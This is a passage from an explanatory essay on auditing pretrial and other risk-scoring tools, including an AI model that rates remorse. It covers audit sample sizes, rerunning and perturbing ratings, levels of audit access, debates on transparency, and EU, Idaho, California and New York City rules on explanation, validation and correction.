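Here p is the error rate the auditor expects, m is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. For an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 385 files after rounding up. A margin of five points would need only 139 files, and a margin of two would need 865. The number of cases in the county hardly matters, and a state with a million cases would also need about 385 files for a three-point margin.

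If each remorse rating takes half an hour, one person can rate 385 files in about five weeks. That is manageable, but it gives the error rate for only one input across the whole county. To compare black and white defendants, the auditor needs about 385 files from each group, and the difference between the two error rates will still have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The 4,000 cases with 1 to 3 recorded points matter most, because the remorse rating alone decides the person's category. A random sample of 385 files would include about 154 of these cases, which gives a margin of error of nearly five percentage points for the group. These files may also be more ambiguous than average, and if their error rate is 20%, the auditor needs 683 of them to reduce the margin to three percentage points.

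Second raters make mistakes as well. Suppose the original yes-or-no ratings are wrong 10% of the time, the second raters are wrong 5% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated. The two will then disagree in 14% of files:

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

An auditor who counted every disagreement as an error would overstate the error rate by four points. A third reader can settle the 54 or so disputed files in the sample, and this check will miss only about two files, where both earlier ratings were wrong. A third reader helps less with remorse than with missed hearings, because three careful readers may share the same prejudice about how a remorseful person sounds.

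### Running the AI ratings again

An auditor uses second raters to test whether the model's rating was right, and reruns the model to test whether the county's records show how it got that rating. The auditor gives the same version of the model the same text and instructions, perhaps 20 times. If the model returns "no remorse" in 11 of the 20 runs, the defendant could almost as easily have been put in a different category. If it never returns "no remorse", something has probably changed that the county did not record.

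This step is impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the model. A county could require the vendor to keep each version running for as long as anyone can challenge a decision based on it. The county could also use a model whose weights anyone can download, and store a copy with the case records.

In the fourth step, the auditor can change answers on the form and add up the points again to find everyone whose category depends on a single entry, including the 4,000 people above. The auditor can also change the file itself to test what affects the model's ratings. For example, the auditor might delete a man's address, or replace it with one from another neighborhood, and ask for a new remorse rating. If many ratings change, defendants are getting points for where they live.

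Changing one input at a time can miss a case in which two small errors together put someone in the wrong category. But a form with nine inputs, like the PSA's, has only 36 pairs of inputs, so a computer can easily test those too.

### From a sample to the people in it

Comparing scores with outcomes requires data that agencies are often reluctant to hold, such as each person's race. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now lets organizations that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The auditor also needs dates to avoid repeating ProPublica's mistake about follow-up periods.

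When reviewing overrides, the auditor can check judges' factual reasons against the case file. If a judge wrote that a missed hearing was a clerk's mistake, somebody should have corrected the entry. To learn how much the recommendation influences judges, the county could withhold it from them in a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

The last step, correcting individual cases, is the one that helps defendants. If remorse ratings are wrong for 10% of the 4,000 people whose category depends on them, 400 people are in the wrong category. A random sample of 385 would identify only about 15 of them. To find the others, the county has to recheck all 4,000 files, starting with those of people still in jail. Someone then has to reopen the decisions, because a mistake can remain uncorrected even after officials admit it, as happened in Rodriguez's case.

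An auditor who depends on the county or the vendor for work may also find fewer mistakes, much as forensic experts gave scores that favored the side they thought had hired them. A court or a state agency should therefore choose the auditor.

### Four levels of access

Most of these steps don't require anyone to look inside the AI model. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish between sending a model questions and reading its answers, examining its internal workings, and seeing the documents, code and data behind it. They argue that auditors who can only ask questions will miss too much. Adding what the public can already see gives four levels for a scoring tool:

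| Level | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Published points and cut-offs | Check one person's sum, if that person shares the answers |
| Running the tool on chosen cases | Repeat ratings and change inputs |
| Case files, logs, outcomes and development code | Recheck inputs, test weights, find mistakes in how the designers prepared the data |
| The AI model's internal workings | Look for signs that the model uses information it should ignore |

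The third level probably matters most here, since it exposed PATTERN's worst mistakes. The fourth level might help explain why a remorse rating changes with a man's address, but the auditor can find that it changes without looking inside the system.

### Does the model itself have to be open?

Rudin and colleagues argue that typing mistakes and missing data are common in criminal records, and that a complicated model makes them harder to find. They also think people can argue more productively about whether a formula is fair when they can read it. They consider openness itself a kind of fairness, because nobody should face a life-changing decision from an error-prone system without an explanation that can be verified. But they also mention a case in which nobody found a mistake in a transparent tool's score in time, although the open formula made it possible to find. The mistake led to the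 release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail.

Dancy (2023), in *Transparency*, asks for less. She thinks that to justify using an algorithm, we need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, we also need to know which facts influence the prediction. Testers can learn all this without reading the code, by measuring accuracy on different datasets and adjusting the inputs.

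This standard is too weak for an audit, although it is attractive for large AI models, whose billions of internal numbers would be meaningless to most readers. Adjusting PATTERN's inputs would have shown that age affected the score, as intended, but probably not that the developers had measured age on the wrong date. Dancy's tests can help a county decide whether to adopt a tool, but a defendant also needs to know whether his own score is right.

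A third position in philosophy is that people should care less about how an algorithm reached a decision than about whether anyone can explain why the decision is correct. On this view, a decision is justifiable if somebody can give good reasons for it that the person affected can understand. Suppose a parole board tells a prisoner that a very reliable psychiatrist considers him dangerous. The prisoner will still want to know what makes him dangerous now, and the board could publish every step of the psychiatrist's method without telling him.

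An auditor can see how a formula works and still not know whether it measures the right thing. One American health care algorithm used patients' expected medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Researchers could see how it calculated those costs, but this didn't show whether cost was the right basis for deciding who got extra care.

Defenders of justifiability accept that the reasons may come from a second AI system that had no part in the original decision. They argue that the source of a reason doesn't affect whether it is good, and that people are better at spotting flaws in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one. The experiments on AI explanations described earlier cast some doubt on the second claim.

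If a clerk wrongly records that a defendant missed a hearing, an AI system can still write a sensible argument for cash bail that mentions his other charge and his conviction. The argument might even be sound, but it would not reveal the clerk's mistake. To correct the score, an auditor has to trace how it was produced. Justification matters more for the cut-off, the recommendation and the judge's ruling, where the county and the judge should be able to say why a given risk calls for a given response.

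### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) regard companies and agencies that make algorithmic decisions as agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can serve his own interests instead, like a fund manager who picks investments for the fees. A company that says disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people cheat may be sincere or may be hiding a bad product, and outsiders can't tell which without some disclosure.

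They would therefore treat such claims as open to challenge and use a tool's errors to decide when to demand more information. If its accuracy differs between social groups, or if it makes many more mistakes of one kind than the other, the presumption would be that the company must disclose more. COMPAS would have triggered this presumption in Broward County because its false positive rates were unequal.

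Some gap of this kind is usually unavoidable, so the test might apply to nearly every risk tool. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the presumption only requires the company to explain itself, and the company could show that its tool's gap was unavoidable.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that disclosure can be partial. An agency could publish error rates and show the code only to a regulator. What to publish depends partly on whether people could use it to cheat. A defendant can't change his age, and if he attends every hearing to keep his score low, he is doing what the court wants, which Cofone and Strandburg don't count as cheating.

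Remorse is different because lawyers who knew the exact instructions given to the model could write apology letters to suit them. That is a reason to show the instructions only to auditors. It is also a reason not to score remorse, since defendants with good lawyers will submit better letters even without seeing the instructions.

### Europe: a right to an explanation

Two rulings on credit scores have given Europeans stronger rights to question a score than most Americans have. Both interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Police and prosecutors work under a separate directive, so the rulings apply to criminal justice only by analogy.

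The first is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and weights secret. It said it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

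The judges rejected this division of responsibility. Banks almost always refused a loan when they received a low score. The judges held that when a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR. Otherwise the agency could decline to explain because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

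American courts could use this reasoning against the circular excuses described earlier, though it would not cover every tool. Louisiana's risk rating would clearly count as a decision because it can rule out parole automatically. It is less clear whether the PSA in Dane County would count, since the judge often rejected its recommendation.

The second ruling came in CK's case. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, explains that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be short and clear. The judges suggested telling her how much the result would have changed with different data, which is the audit's fourth step applied to one person.

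This is a sensible rule for CK but falls short of what her court's expert wanted. A short explanation may be as false as the one she first received, and she can't recompute anything from it. The judgment partly solves this by sending disputed trade secrets to a court or regulator, which must see the material and decide how much of it the person may have. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. A court could therefore have an expert redo the calculation and give CK the result.

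### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act covers more of the seven steps, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, uses in education, employment, law enforcement and border management. Providers of high-risk systems must document them and build in automatic logging. Organizations that use these systems must assign people who can understand and reject the output, and must keep the logs for at least six months. An auditor could then rerun recent ratings, but six months is short for a score that may affect a prison term, and too short for a two-year study of reoffending.

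The Act might also miss a simple points table, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their results, not software that only follows rules written by people. An AI model that rates remorse would be much harder to exclude from the Act.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use when the duties take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A government could therefore install a tool in 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two years before the duties applied.

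The amended Act also gives the EU's AI Office strong audit powers. The Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. But it supervises only certain systems, mainly those built by the same corporate group that made the underlying general-purpose model, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If a contractor built a court's remorse rater on another company's model, national authorities would supervise the rater.

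### Idaho and California open different records

Idaho's law on pretrial tools comes closest to giving an auditor what the first steps require. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, as published by FindLaw, lets the public inspect, audit and test the records that a tool's builder used to develop or validate it. Defendants may review the calculations and data behind their own scores, and nobody can use trade secrecy to keep the development records out of a lawsuit. EPIC's *Idaho enacts law requiring transparency in pre trial risk assessments* (2019) calls it the first state law of its kind. Under such a law, Loomis could have seen how much each of his 21 answers counted.

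The original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019), would also have made the state show that a tool was "free of bias" before using it, but the final law dropped this requirement. The wording was a poor standard, because no imperfect tool could be free of bias under every definition. Without the requirement, Idaho lets anyone who wants to test a tool see the records, but it doesn't require anyone to test one.

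The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools on recent data, from their own area if possible, and publish the studies. They must also publish the items, the weights and details of how staff score each item. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives July 1, 2021 as the deadline for the first validation and requires another at least every three years. Sacramento County Probation (2022) notes in its study of the PSA that the law defines validation to include measuring any disparate effect or bias.

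This covers the fifth step well, but an agency could apparently meet the requirement without checking any answers against case files. The law is also vague about what should happen when a study finds bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) offers four general recommendations and leaves each county to develop its own strategy.

### New York City's hiring audits

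New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known American law that requires outside audits of automated decisions. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

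The test doesn't measure whether a tool judges applicants accurately. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would get nearly perfect ratios, and one that misread half of everyone's résumés might too. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool, and outsiders can't check that decision. The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

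### Who can demand a correction?

| Law | Who can demand a correction | What that person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person scored | Correction of wrong data, and human review of an automated decision |
| EU AI Act | Regulators; the person affected can ask for an explanation or complain | Changes to the system, but no clear right to a new decision |
| Idaho | Nobody under this section | A defendant can take the records to the judge |
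| California | Nobody, it seems, under SB 36 | The agency must validate the tool again within three years |
| New York City | Nobody under this law | An applicant can complain, and the city can fine the employer |

The GDPR is the strongest of these, but enforcing it can be slow, as CK found. She won a final ruling in October 2019 that the credit agency had not explained itself properly. The city authorities in Vienna then refused to enforce the ruling, even though the agency had given her no further information. More than five years after the ruling, the EU's judges sent the case back for an Austrian court to decide what the agency still had to tell her.

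The AI Act's right to an explanation may also be delayed. The EU didn't postpone the right itself, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems don't take effect for hiring or law enforcement until December 2027.

Even a fast procedure would help only people who suspect a mistake. Most of the 400 people in the wrong category in the invented county would have no reason to suspect one, and neither would a man whose remorse rating resulted from an unannounced change of model. An auditor could find these people, but none of these laws clearly requires anyone to reopen a case because an audit found an error in it. A legislature could require the agency to notify everyone whose category changes when their cases are rescored, and could give each of them the right to a new decision within a fixed number of days.
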